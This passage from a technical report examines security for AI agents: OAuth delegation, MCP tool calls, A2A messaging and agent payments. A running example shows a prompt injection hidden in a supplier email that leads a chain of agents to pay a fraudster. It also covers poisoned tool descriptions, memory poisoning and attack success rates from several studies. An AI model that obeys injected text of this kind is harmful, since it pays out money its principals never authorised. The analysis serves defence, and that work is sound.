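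Inherited expiry gives the shortest delay without extra messages, but it can interrupt legitimate work. If the payment agent receives the job after four minutes, it has one minute left, and a slow payment tool may use that up. The authorization server can avoid this by giving each token a fresh five-minute lifetime and checking the employee's status at every exchange. If it learns of the withdrawal at once, it would refuse any exchange after 10:00, and tokens it had already issued would expire within five minutes.

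That condition is hard to meet across organisations. With the Identity Assertion grant, the company's identity provider can refuse to issue new grants, but the payment firm controls its own access tokens. If those tokens last an hour, the agent may be able to keep making payments for most of an hour after the company cuts it off. The OpenID Foundation group suggests the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security events between systems in real time, as one way to tell other organisations that access has been revoked.

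The group also recommends revocation lists, or introspection, in which a service checks a token with the issuer before accepting it. Introspection can nearly eliminate the delay before a revocation takes effect, but only at services that use it, and payments stop if the issuer is unavailable. No form of revocation can reverse a transfer that the bank has already made. For most agent work, the group wants tokens that expire within minutes. Whether they last five or fifteen minutes matters little compared with the four-month tokens its members found in a production system.

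### Permission without purpose

Even `authorization_details` can't fully express why the employee wants something done. A token can limit the agent to invoice 2291 and 840 euros, but it can't cover a condition that nobody has recorded, such as whether the goods arrived intact. An employee who asks an agent to "sort out the supplier's complaint" may want it to apologise, while the agent has permission to issue refunds.

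The timing of OAuth consent is also awkward for agents. The employee approves a list of permissions before the application starts. This is reasonable for a calendar program because its developer has already decided how it will use each permission, but an agent decides as it works. If the agent requests only the permissions it obviously needs, it may have to stop halfway because the invoice refers to a purchase order in another system. If it requests every permission it might need, the employee approves broad access for steps that nobody has planned yet.

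Asking the employee again at each step would tie the action back to her consent, but it would also produce so many approval requests that, as NIST warned, people stop reading them. The OpenID Foundation group prefers policies that users set in advance and the authorization system enforces. For exceptions, it points to Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an OpenID standard that lets the server contact the employee separately, for instance on her phone, while the agent waits.

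SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), another response to NIST, goes further. It objects to requiring a new OAuth connection with a person involved for each agent interaction. The company, which sells digital credentials, proposes giving each agent a lasting identity and separate, short-lived credentials for particular capabilities, each traceable to a person or organisation. An agent that needs more capabilities would send a request that an approver can understand without having followed the task. But somebody would still have to decide in advance which capabilities a task requires, which is also the difficult part of OAuth consent. SpruceID recommended that the NCCoE build a demonstration to compare the two approaches, which would be more informative than either side's claims.

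### Actors on record but not enforced

Token 3 contains the whole chain of authority, with the payment agent as the current actor and the orchestrator nested inside. Jones and colleagues specify that a service receiving the token must base its access decision only on the token's main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the service must not use them to refuse, for example, a payment that has passed through an untrusted agent.

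This keeps access rules simple, but it means the company has to stop an untrusted agent at the exchange where it first asks for authority, because the payment tool may not reject it later based on the nested claims. Those claims still help an investigator trace how the authority reached the payment agent.

They would not lead that investigator to the fraudster's email. The mail agent found the invoice and returned some text, but it never passed on authority to pay, so it doesn't appear in token 3. An actor chain records who delegated to whom. To find out who supplied the account number, the company needs a separate record of where its data came from.

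Many tokens don't even identify the current actor. In the blog post *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, McGuinness complains that developers treat actor claims as optional. A receiving service may have to guess whether an agent is involved, using the context or the identifier of the application that requested the token. He considers this tolerable inside one product but not between products from different companies. He proposes a shared set of rules for using the existing claim, which is easier than creating a new claim but works only if many developers adopt the rules.

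### More than one organisation, more than one principal

The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that passes from a person to her own agent, then to a specialised agent, and then to an outside service agent. The last service may see only the agent calling it, not the person or any earlier agent. Identity chaining can carry this information across each boundary, but every organisation involved must preserve it and trust the previous organisation's server. If a billing company in the middle issues a new token in its own name, the chain breaks even if every signature is valid.

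Attenuation is also harder to check across a boundary. The company's server can verify that 840 euros is less than 1,000, but not that the payment firm's "standard" permission is narrower than its own "payments" permission, because each firm defines its own terms. The two firms need either a shared format or an agreed translation, and an error in the translation could give the agent more authority than the employee has.

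Some agents work for several people at once, which OAuth's model of one owner and one application doesn't cover. The group's example is an agent in a chat channel with twelve members who have different permissions. Suppose only one member may pay invoices, up to 5,000 euros each. If the agent has only the permissions that all twelve share, it can't pay any invoices. If it has every permission that any member holds, the other eleven can use it to pay invoices they aren't allowed to pay themselves, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

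The company could instead apply the permissions of whoever makes each request. That fits the attenuation rule, because each request starts with one person's authority. But the agent reads the whole channel, so a message from one of the eleven may influence what it does when the twelfth asks for a payment. The token would correctly name the person who asked, even though someone with no authority to pay had influenced the request.

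## Securing the call from an agent to a tool

In the invoice example, the payment agent spends the company's money through a tool call, so the call is the company's last chance to stop the fraud before the payment firm acts. Many agents make such calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for finding and using outside tools. Anthropic created MCP and donated it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits and over 950 servers in Anthropic's own directory. The download count overstates the number of users because automated systems download the same kit repeatedly.

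### From tool list to result

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's software that communicates with it. Here the payment firm runs the server and the company runs the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the exchange:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types.
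2. The model reads these details in its context, selects a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The client sends the choice to the server as a `tools/call` request.
4. The server checks the request, acts on it and returns a result.

After the mail agent has passed on the fraudster's account number, the core of the payment agent's request might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": {
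    "invoice": "2291",
    "amount": 840,
    "account": "FRAUDSTER-ACCOUNT"
  }
}
```

The server can check these arguments against the schema and reject, for example, a call that lacks an amount. But the schema only requires `account` to be text, so both the supplier's account and the fraudster's pass. A tool that looked up the account in the supplier record wouldn't need this argument, but the outside payment firm doesn't have that record, so it has to use the number it receives.

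MCP is stricter with servers than with clients. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Clients "should" ask users before sensitive operations, show them the arguments of the call, check results and keep a log. In a specification, "should" permits exceptions for good reasons, so an agent that pays invoices without asking anyone can still conform to MCP.

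### How the client obtains a token

Authorization is optional in MCP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), remote servers that support it should follow a set of rules based on OAuth 2.1, an IETF draft that combines OAuth 2.0 with later security advice. The client obtains a token for the payment server as follows:

1. The client calls the payment server without a token. The server refuses and returns the address of a metadata document, ideally along with the scopes the request needs.
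2. The client reads that document to find the authorization server, then reads the authorization server's own metadata to learn how to request a token.
3. The client identifies itself, either with an identifier that the two sides arranged beforehand or with the address of a web document that describes it.
4. The client opens the employee's browser at the authorization server, where she logs in and approves the request. The request names the payment server in a `resource` parameter and includes a hash of a secret that the client has just generated.
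5. The authorization server returns a one-time code. The client checks who issued it, then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret, a protection called PKCE.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The payment server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and names this server as its audience.

The audience check stops one tool provider from using a token at another. If the agent also uses a translation tool, and an attacker takes over that tool's server, the payment server will reject any token he collects there. This works only if the authorization server restricts the token to the server named in `resource`, and some don't support that. The client has to send `resource` even when the authorization server doesn't support it, and the payment server has to reject any token it can't confirm was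 meant for it.

The rules on scopes are less protective. When a token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the call and list what is missing. The client should then request the missing scopes along with all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. This spares the employee repeated approvals, but it also lets the agent accumulate permissions. A payment agent that once needed permission to issue a refund may still have it when it pays the next invoice. To limit the agent to the permissions each task needs, the company has to obtain a separate, narrow token for every task, which MCP allows but doesn't require.

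None of these steps protects a server that runs on the employee's computer and exchanges data with the client directly. Under MCP, such a server should take its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts.

### A separate token for each service

The payment server may have to call a bank to make the transfer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from forwarding the token it received from the client, a practice called token passthrough. The server must instead use a separate token from the bank's authorization server.

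Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. The bank's log could show a forwarded request under the wrong identity, which would complicate an investigation. Clients could also use a token directly with the bank, bypassing the payment server's rate limits and checks. If the payment server forwarded tokens without checking them, a thief could send a stolen token through it to the bank.

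The ban limits the damage from a stolen token, but if the payment server uses its own account at the bank, the bank can see only the payment firm, not the employee. Token exchange could preserve the employee's identity, but the core MCP rules don't require it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges in its November roadmap that its authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", whereas agents may act for absent users or start other agents that should have less authority. The project plans work on agent identity, token exchange and DPoP, which ties a token to a key. An optional extension already lets a company approve servers centrally through its identity provider, using the Identity Assertion grant.

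### What changed in 2026

The current Model Context Protocol specification is dated 28 July 2026. In late November, the project's list of announcements, *21 posts tagged mcp*, included no newer version, and the roadmap had moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027.

Most of the authorization rules are older than the July 2026 version. The Model Context Protocol project added server metadata and the `resource` parameter in June 2025, and a way to request scopes as they become necessary in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July release and considers none of them a new concept in authorization.

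One refinement protects clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who controls one server could trick the client into sending him an authorization code issued by another. The client must now record which issuer it expects and compare it with the issuer named in the reply. If the reply names no issuer, the client may still proceed unless the authorization server has advertised that it will include one. The project expects to require the issuer's name in a later version.

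The July changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project also ties a client's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them. It deprecates dynamic registration, in which clients sign up automatically with each authorization server, in favour of the web document in step 3. Deprecated features remain for at least twelve months, so companies will encounter both methods for some time.

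The largest change is that MCP no longer has sessions, which let a server remember a client's earlier requests. Every request must now be self-contained. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-finished batch of payments, gives the agent an identifier called a handle, which the agent returns with its next call. If the server accepts the handle alone as proof of permission, anyone who guesses or steals it can change the batch. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore advises servers to check ownership on every call.

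Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new specification shifts enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers. This is true for systems that relied on the session to carry permissions, but Nwodo and Garg (2026) point out that not every implementation relied on sessions for identity or authorization. A server that already checked the caller's token and ownership on each call has little to change.

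The release also lets companies enforce rules using the headers of a web request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement explains that these headers now carry the method and tool name, so a gateway can block `pay_invoice` without reading the rest of the message. This is safe only if the server compares the headers with the message. Otherwise an attacker could put a harmless tool name in the header and a payment in the body. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* notes that servers reject such mismatches. Even an accurate header only identifies the tool, so the gateway cannot use it to tell the fraudster's payment from a legitimate one made with the same tool.

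### A valid call with the wrong account

Suppose the payment firm recognises only a general "payments" scope. The payment agent has a token that the employee approved, and it sends the call with the fraudster's account number. The payment server then checks the following:

| Check | Result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Input schema | Pass | The call has an invoice number, an amount and an account in the right format |
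| Signature and expiry | Pass | The expected authorization server issued the token, and it is still current |
| Audience | Pass | The token is meant for the payment server |
| Scope | Pass | The token permits payments |
| Rate limit | Pass | The agent has not made too many calls |

All five results are correct. The server checks the call against a format, a token and a counter, none of which records that the employee wanted to pay this supplier. The token was issued before the mail agent read the email, so it can't show where the account number came from.

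In *Why MCP security is different*, Schneider traces the confused deputy problem to a lack of user context, since MCP doesn't inherently give a server the identity of the user who started a request. An OAuth token for the employee can provide that identity, but in this case the server could identify her correctly and still pay the wrong account.

The MCP documents use "confused deputy" for a narrower problem. Some MCP servers connect many clients to another company's service under a single client identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the other company may skip the consent screen when an attacker's client connects through the same server. MCP therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent for each client separately. Meeting this requirement would not by itself stop a payment firm from sending 840 euros to the fraudster.

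### A decision outside the model

WorkOS, a company that sells login and access software, notes that MCP leaves it to the implementer to decide whether to allow a call that arrives with a valid token. The implementer can use a policy decision point, a component outside the model that allows or refuses requests according to written rules. A policy enforcement point holds the call until it receives the decision. In the invoice example, the enforcement point would be a gateway between the payment agent and the payment firm.

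OpenID AuthZEN gives the two components a common language, so that a company can replace one without rewriting the other. The OpenID Foundation approved its Authorization API 1.0 as a final specification in early 2026. A request names a subject (who is acting), an action, a resource and, optionally, the context. The gateway could send this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "payment-agent" },
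  "action": { "name": "pay_invoice" },
  "resource": { "type": "invoice", "id": "2291" },
  "context": {
    "amount": 840,
    "account": "FRAUDSTER-ACCOUNT",
    "acting_for": "employee-17"
  }
}
```

The policy decision point looks up the invoice and the supplier, applies the company's rule and returns `true` or `false`. AuthZEN doesn't provide the rule. For this payment, the company might write:

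```text
Allow pay_invoice only if:
  the invoice is approved and unpaid
  the amount matches the invoice and is at most 1,000 euros
  the account matches the supplier record
  the account in that record came from a signed contract
    or a call to the supplier's known number
```

The last condition tests the origin of the data. It matters if the fraudster first persuades someone to update the supplier record, because the altered record would then match his account. The rule would have these effects:

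| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| The email supplies a new account, and the record is unchanged | Stopped |
| A clerk changes the record and gives the email as the source | Stopped |
| A clerk records a confirmation call that she never made | Missed |
| The agent requests 8,400 euros instead of 840 | Stopped |
| The employee knows that the goods arrived broken, but nobody marked the invoice as disputed | Missed |
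| The supplier really has changed banks | Stopped until someone confirms the new account |

The policy decision point must take the invoice amount and the origin of the account from company records, because a hijacked agent could report whatever values would pass the rule. The gateway must forward exactly the arguments that the policy decision point approved, and refuse the call if it gets no answer. The gateway must also be the agent's only route to the payment firm, since an agent with its own copy of the payment credential could bypass it.

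If the connection breaks before the payment server replies, MCP requires any retry to be a new request with a new identifier, but the first payment may already have gone through. The NSA's May 2026 guidance, quoted in TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, warns that MCP doesn't directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. The rule above would catch the repeat only if the company marks the invoice as paid before the second call arrives. Otherwise the payment firm has to refuse the duplicate.

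Many tasks have no record to check against, so some developers use a coarser rule based on where data comes from. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to label a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action. The company then keeps any one agent from using both kinds. This would stop one agent from both reading email and making payments. But in the invoice example, separate agents already do these tasks, and the fraud works because one passes the account number to the other. To prevent this, the red label would have to follow the data through the orchestrator. MCP has no agreed way to do this, though the Model Context Protocol project lists trust and sensitivity annotations among its draft proposals.

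### Altered descriptions and compromised packages

The gateway can check the arguments of a call, but the tool itself may be malicious. The model reads each tool's description before choosing one, so a prompt injection in a description can affect the model even if it never calls that tool. For example, a translation tool's description could contain an instruction to send the tool a copy of every invoice.

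A tool's description can also change after the company has approved it. Schneider warns that the operator of a remote server can change it at any time, without any action by the victim. If the server is local and arrives as a software package, the user has to install an update first, which gives the company a chance to inspect it, though Schneider thinks few companies do.

MCP servers can notify clients when their tool list changes, but a dishonest operator can choose not to send the notice. It is safer to store a hash of each approved tool's name, description and schema, compare it every time the client fetches the list, and block any tool that has changed until someone reviews it. This wouldn't catch a server whose code changes while its description stays the same. The false Postmark server in OWASP's list copied messages, which a hash of its description wouldn't have revealed. The company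 can install only pinned versions of packages from known publishers and verify their signatures, but with a remote server it has to rely on the operator or limit what the server receives.

Servers can also attach annotations that label a tool as read-only or destructive, which a client might use to decide when to ask for approval. However, a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained in March that annotations are only hints, and that clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. A tool without annotations counts by default as one that can make destructive changes, which is the safer assumption.

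The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published a guide to MCP security in January 2026 that sorts nearly 40 threats into 12 categories. It covers altered tools and compromised packages as well as identity and access control. A company can use it to check that it hasn't focused only on access tokens, which don't protect against malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

### Limiting what a local server can reach

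A local MCP server normally runs with the same privileges as the client that starts it. If a clerk installs a server that reads PDF invoices, it may be able to open her other files, copy saved passwords and send them anywhere, even if it never misleads the model.

A sandbox limits this damage by having the operating system restrict what a program can reach. The company could block the PDF tool's network access and let it read only one folder of invoices. *Security Best Practices* recommends restricting access to files, the network and other resources by default and granting more only when the user agrees. MCP requires a client that offers one-click installation to show the exact command it will run, in full, and wait for approval. Few clerks could judge whether such a command is safe, so the restrictions protect the company more than the approval does.

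The coalition's guide also recommends sandboxes for servers that can change files, run commands or execute code written by a model. Least privilege and a strict list of permitted network addresses, both among the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, serve the same purpose. The list would stop a compromised PDF tool from sending invoices to an attacker's website, but it would not stop the 840-euro payment, because the payment firm has to be on the list.

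Clients that run on a company's servers need network restrictions too. To find an authorization server, a client follows addresses supplied by the MCP server. A malicious MCP server can supply an address inside the company's network and use the client to reach systems that outsiders can't. *Security Best Practices* advises blocking private addresses and sending these requests through a proxy that enforces the block.

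A company can also separate tools that read data from tools that change it, so that an agent can read widely without being able to change what it reads. The Agentic AI Foundation cites a GitHub system for automated software work that runs its MCP server read-only, sends changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and uses a gateway to control which tools an agent can see.

### What surveys of MCP servers have found

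Several surveys suggest that many servers lack basic protections. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,899 open-source servers using a general code analysis tool and a scanner built for MCP. It found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and signs of poisoned tools in 5.5% of those the MCP scanner checked. These figures are rough estimates because automated tools raise false alarms and miss flaws.

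Credentials appear to be a more common problem. The security company Astrix examined more than 5,200 open-source servers in 2025 and reported that 88% needed credentials. About 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix sells products that address this problem, but in November 2026 the MCP project's own roadmap still described existing servers as relying on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens.

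Both surveys studied published code, which includes abandoned experiments that nobody runs. Knostic, another security company, searched the internet for running servers in 2025 and found 1,862. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. Some may have been public on purpose, and a server that lists its tools for anyone may still require a token before it runs them.

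In January 2026 the security company BlueRock reported that 36.7% of the more than 7,000 servers it analysed might let an attacker redirect their requests to internal systems. This figure measures possible exposure, not confirmed break-ins. The four samples differ too much to show whether security improved between 2025 and 2026, and all of them predate the July specification. They still give a company good reason to check how a server handles credentials before connecting an agent to it, because a server can support MCP without using any of its authorization rules.

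## Securing orchestration and communication between agents

Unlike a conventional tool, which runs fixed code on the arguments it receives, an agent interprets a request, chooses its own steps and may pass part of the work to another firm's agent. The company in the invoice example therefore has to decide how far one agent should rely on another's output. The answer depends partly on which agents exchange messages and which of them checks the results.

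### Orchestrators, chains and peers

In the invoice example, an orchestrator directs two workers. Both return their results to it, so the company can check them in one place, but an attacker who misleads the orchestrator can misdirect both workers. In a chain, the mail agent would pass its result directly to the payment agent, and a check at any step would protect the steps after it. Peers exchange messages without a lead agent, so an attacker can't take over the whole group through one agent's commands. However, three peers that repeat the same email can look like three independent sources.

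To measure how errors spread between agents, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked the fraction of agents that adopted it. In chains of agents, the fraction rose one step at a time. Agents that received the error from several neighbours were more likely to adopt it. As a simplified illustration, if each neighbour independently persuades an agent with probability q, the chance that at least one of k neighbours succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 30%, the chance rises from 30% with one neighbour to about 66% with three.

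An orchestrator can catch errors before they spread. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for n agents that do separate subtasks, each with error probability p, where one surviving error spoils the job. If the orchestrator catches each error with probability d, then:

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Four agents that each make errors 5% of the time would spoil 18.5% of jobs without a check, but only 4.9% if the orchestrator caught three quarters of the errors. The same paper cites measurements in which independent agents multiplied the error rate by 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents by 4.4. Under the formula, the multiplier can't exceed the number of agents, so any group of fewer than 18 that reached 17.2 must have violated one of the formula's assumptions, possibly the assumption that an agent makes errors as often in a group as it does alone.

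For the invoice, d may be close to zero because the fraudster's account number looks like any other. An orchestrator that reads only the mail agent's answer has no basis for rejecting the number, so it also needs the supplier record.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found a strong association between how agents were arranged and how they failed (χ² = 409.9). In centralised systems, the lead agent's criteria for a correct result drifted away from its workers'. Where agents worked as peers, they got stuck waiting for one another or confused their roles. The systems may have differed in other ways, so the arrangement is not necessarily the cause.

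The riskiest arrangement may be a shared pool of information that every agent can read and write. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, cites tests in which shared pools were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised groups absorbed local errors. This is compatible with the 17.2 figure because the independent agents in that comparison did not check one another's work, as agents in a decentralised group can.

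### A payment over A2A

Suppose the payment agent now belongs to the payment firm, and the company's orchestrator reaches it through Agent2Agent (A2A), the open protocol for handing tasks to other agents. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, divides an exchange into roughly five steps, which here would be:

1. The payment firm publishes an Agent Card, a file at a standard address on its website, and the orchestrator's software fetches it.
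2. The software reads the card, which lists the agent's skills, its network addresses and the login methods it accepts.
3. The software logs in by one of those methods, such as OAuth, and sends a message.
4. The payment agent either answers directly or creates a task with its own identifier. The task may then complete, fail or pause for more information.
5. The payment agent returns its output, here a confirmation of payment. A2A calls such an output an artifact.

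The orchestrator receives only the payment agent's output and has no access to its model, memory or tools. Firms can therefore cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but the company running the orchestrator can't inspect how the payment agent reached its result.

Google announced A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, with a message format that older software can't read without a compatibility mode. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced in August that the project had joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. In November, Rijo listed 1.0.1 as the stable version and 1.1 as a release candidate. More than 150 organisations back A2A, though they may not all run it.

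### What A2A secures and what it leaves open

An attacker could copy the payment firm's card and change only the address, so that the orchestrator sends its tasks to him. The payment firm can prevent this by signing the card. The orchestrator's software puts the card's contents into a standard order and checks the signature with the firm's public key. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) stresses that a valid signature proves only that nobody altered the card. The company must still decide whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. The card's text may also enter the orchestrator's context, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection in a skill's description, and a valid signature would not make that description safe.

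A2A requires the payment firm to check the caller's authority for every operation on a task, before revealing whether the task exists. A caller therefore can't read or cancel a task just by knowing its identifier. But A2A lets the payment firm decide what counts as authority.

The protocol is similarly incomplete on approvals. If the payment agent needs permission to pay a new account, it can pause the task and explain why. If the orchestrator is working for another agent, it can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Any credential should return by a separate channel, because every agent along the chain could read one sent in a message. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what the approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. AGNTCY, an open-source project that develops identity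 software for agents, suggests a token tied to one task, one action and one resource, but does not issue such tokens yet.

The content of an A2A message is harder to control than an MCP tool call. The core of the orchestrator's message might look like this:

```json
{
  "messageId": "payment-2291",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Pay invoice 2291, 840 euros, to FRAUDSTER-ACCOUNT." }
  ]
}
```

An MCP call has a tool name and a separate `account` argument, which a gateway can compare with the supplier record. Here, both are embedded in a sentence, so the gateway might need a language model to find them. Its fixed rule would then depend on the same kind of component it is meant to constrain.

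The two firms could instead agree to send payments as structured data, which A2A permits. AGNTCY also proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation it wants. The receiver would use the declaration only to narrow the sender's existing authority, so that a hijacked agent could not gain permission to make refunds just by declaring a refund. As of August 2026, no such extension was registered.

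Eon, which runs a cloud data platform, found two further gaps in A2A when it connected its assistant to outside agents. Its account, the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, explains that A2A has no dedicated place for the identity of the person asking. Eon put that identity inside an identifier meant for grouping messages, which works because Eon controls both ends. A2A also didn't carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it, so Eon wrote its own extension.

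### Authentic messages with a false account number

Authentication establishes who sent a message, but the fraud doesn't require anyone to impersonate an agent. The mail agent reads the hidden line and returns the fraudster's account number under its own identity. The orchestrator verifies the mail agent, accepts the result and instructs the payment agent, also under its own identity. The payment agent verifies the orchestrator and pays. Both checks identify the sender correctly, but the second makes matters worse because an account number from a stranger's email now reaches the payment agent from an orchestrator it has every reason to obey.

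*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested such attacks on a system of six agents. Attacks on agents that read outside content succeeded 43% of the time, attacks through messages between agents 31%, and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator 28%. Successful attacks on the orchestrator did the most damage, because they turned the compromise of one agent into a failure of the whole system. In one, the injected text made the orchestrator send sensitive work to an agent that lacked the necessary safeguards.

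*PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems in which one agent plans and another executes, likewise found that corrupting the planner caused more severe failures than corrupting the executor. When testers put hostile text directly into an agent's standing instructions, attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time. That rate is weak evidence of the risk from the fraudster, who can send an email but can't edit those instructions.

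Smaller trials had more mixed results. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), injections mostly failed to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret. One agent did reveal it, but the two others did not repeat it. On a separate A2A system, in which a root agent coordinated several others, two different injections each failed in all five attempts. Five failures are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%. When the testers repeated the first injection up to 15 times, as a fraudster could by sending 15 emails, it succeeded in three of five trials.

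Shared memory can delay the effect of an attack. Suppose the orchestrator saves the fraudster's account number as the supplier's new bank details. Next month the supplier sends a genuine invoice, and the payment agent takes the account number from memory. An email filter would find nothing wrong with that invoice, and the employee's request and token would be new and valid. If the memory records only that the orchestrator wrote the entry, an investigator would have no direct way to trace it to the previous month's email.

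### Testing the remedies

The table applies four remedies to both payments, assuming the company has no other safeguard, such as a check against the supplier record.

| Remedy | The first 840 euros | Next month's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents sign their messages | Missed | Missed |
| Data carries a label showing its origin | Stopped, if every agent preserves the label | Stopped, if the memory preserves it too |
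| The payment agent can't read memory that other agents write | Missed | Stopped, unless the orchestrator repeats the number in a message |
| The mail agent may pass on only an invoice number | Stopped | Stopped |

Signatures are still useful because they stop an outsider from forging the orchestrator's instruction or altering the amount in transit. OWASP lists both attacks under insecure communication.

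The Agent Control Standard's optional profile would record origin labels, which address the actual cause. Every output would inherit the labels of all its inputs, so the orchestrator's summary would still be labeled "external email" when it reached the payment firm. The model must not choose the labels, because the hidden line could instruct it to remove them.

Labels are much less reliable between firms. A2A messages can include extra data, so an extension can carry labels, but a firm that doesn't use the extension may drop them. A dishonest agent could also label its own data "verified". A2A's guidance on extensions, which AGNTCY cites, is to treat such data from outsiders as untrusted. A cautious receiver would therefore let an outside label reduce its trust in data but never increase it.

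Separate memory limits how long an attack lasts. The mail agent could keep notes for its own task, which the company would delete when the task ends. Only a person or a controlled program could update the supplier record. Deleting the notes also discards useful information. A mail agent that has learned that one supplier always sends invoices in two parts would have to learn it again.

Separating agents that read untrusted content from those that act is the strongest of the four, but only if the company also restricts what passes between them. Otherwise the orchestrator undoes the separation by forwarding free text from one to the other. A stricter design would replace this part of the orchestrator with a fixed program. The mail agent would return a four-digit number such as 2291, and the program would reject anything not in that format and take the amount and account from company records.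 A four-digit number leaves almost no room for an instruction, although the fraudster might still get the company to pay a genuine invoice early. This design doesn't suit a task such as answering a complaint, where the agent that acts needs to read what the customer wrote.

### Finding and naming agents

A2A's standard address for Agent Cards helps only if the company already knows the payment firm's website. To find an unfamiliar agent, the company needs a directory. A2A doesn't define a standard interface for directories, so each company has to choose a directory or build its own.

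The A2A cards in a directory describe each agent's skills with names, tags and examples that have no fixed meanings, so an orchestrator's model usually has to judge which agent suits a task. Eon generates its orchestrator's tool descriptions from these cards, so the developer of an outside agent influences how often the orchestrator chooses that agent. Eon therefore added a setting that lets users call an agent by name without allowing the orchestrator to select it.

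Several groups are working on how agents discover one another and on trust between firms. A 2025 Internet-Draft for an Agent Name Service proposes certificate-backed names that include an agent's provider, capability and version. GoDaddy's naming service ties agents to internet domains. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the AI Agent Protocol Community Group began work in 2025 on how agents find, identify and work with one another. Anyone can join the group, and its reports are not W3C standards.

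Before the company's agent can log in at a partner, somebody usually has to register it there and exchange a secret, and do this again for each agent and partner. The IETF draft on Client ID Metadata Documents instead lets the agent's software identify itself with a web address where its public keys can be found. AGNTCY combines this with an Agent Badge, a signed description of the agent in the W3C's Verifiable Credentials format, which a partner can check without a prior relationship. As with a signed card, the partner still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer.

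| Work | What it provides | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | A format for exchanging tasks | Stable specification, version 1.0.1 |
| Verifiable Credentials | Signed claims about a person, firm or agent | W3C standard; its use for agent badges is AGNTCY's own design |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | Login without prior registration | Internet-Draft, which MCP already recommends |
| Agent Name Service | Names and a directory | Proposal in an individual Internet-Draft |
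| W3C AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Discovery, identity and cooperation on the web | Pre-standard work |
| AGNTCY's task-bound token | Approval limited to one task | Illustration only |

### Agent purchases as a test of trust

The parties to a purchase have conflicting interests. A shopper's agent should find a good price, the shop wants to make a sale, and the bank wants evidence that the shopper agreed. Many shops also try to block automated visitors. The Better Identity Coalition told NIST that bot-detection systems can block automation but can't recognise an agent that a customer has authorised, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

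Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide evidence of the shopper's consent. In the original design, a shopper who is present signs a "mandate" for a particular basket, which the shop has also signed. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs a mandate with conditions, such as running shoes for at most 150 euros. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 60 organisations in payments and finance supported AP2. AP2 runs alongside A2A, which doesn't settle payments.

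With such a mandate, the shop and the bank can reject a basket that costs 300 euros without trusting the agent. This limits the loss but can't ensure that the agent chooses well. Hidden text on a web page could still steer it to a worthless pair for 149 euros, and every signature would be valid.

The card networks have their own schemes. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, approved agents sign their web requests so that shops can distinguish them from other bots. Mastercard's Agent Pay, a commercial programme announced in April 2025, gives registered agents a token that stands in for the shopper's card. The networks have an advantage over A2A because banks and shops already accept their rules on membership, disputes and who bears a loss. The company and the payment firm in the invoice example would have to negotiate such rules themselves.

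### Workflows that span several firms

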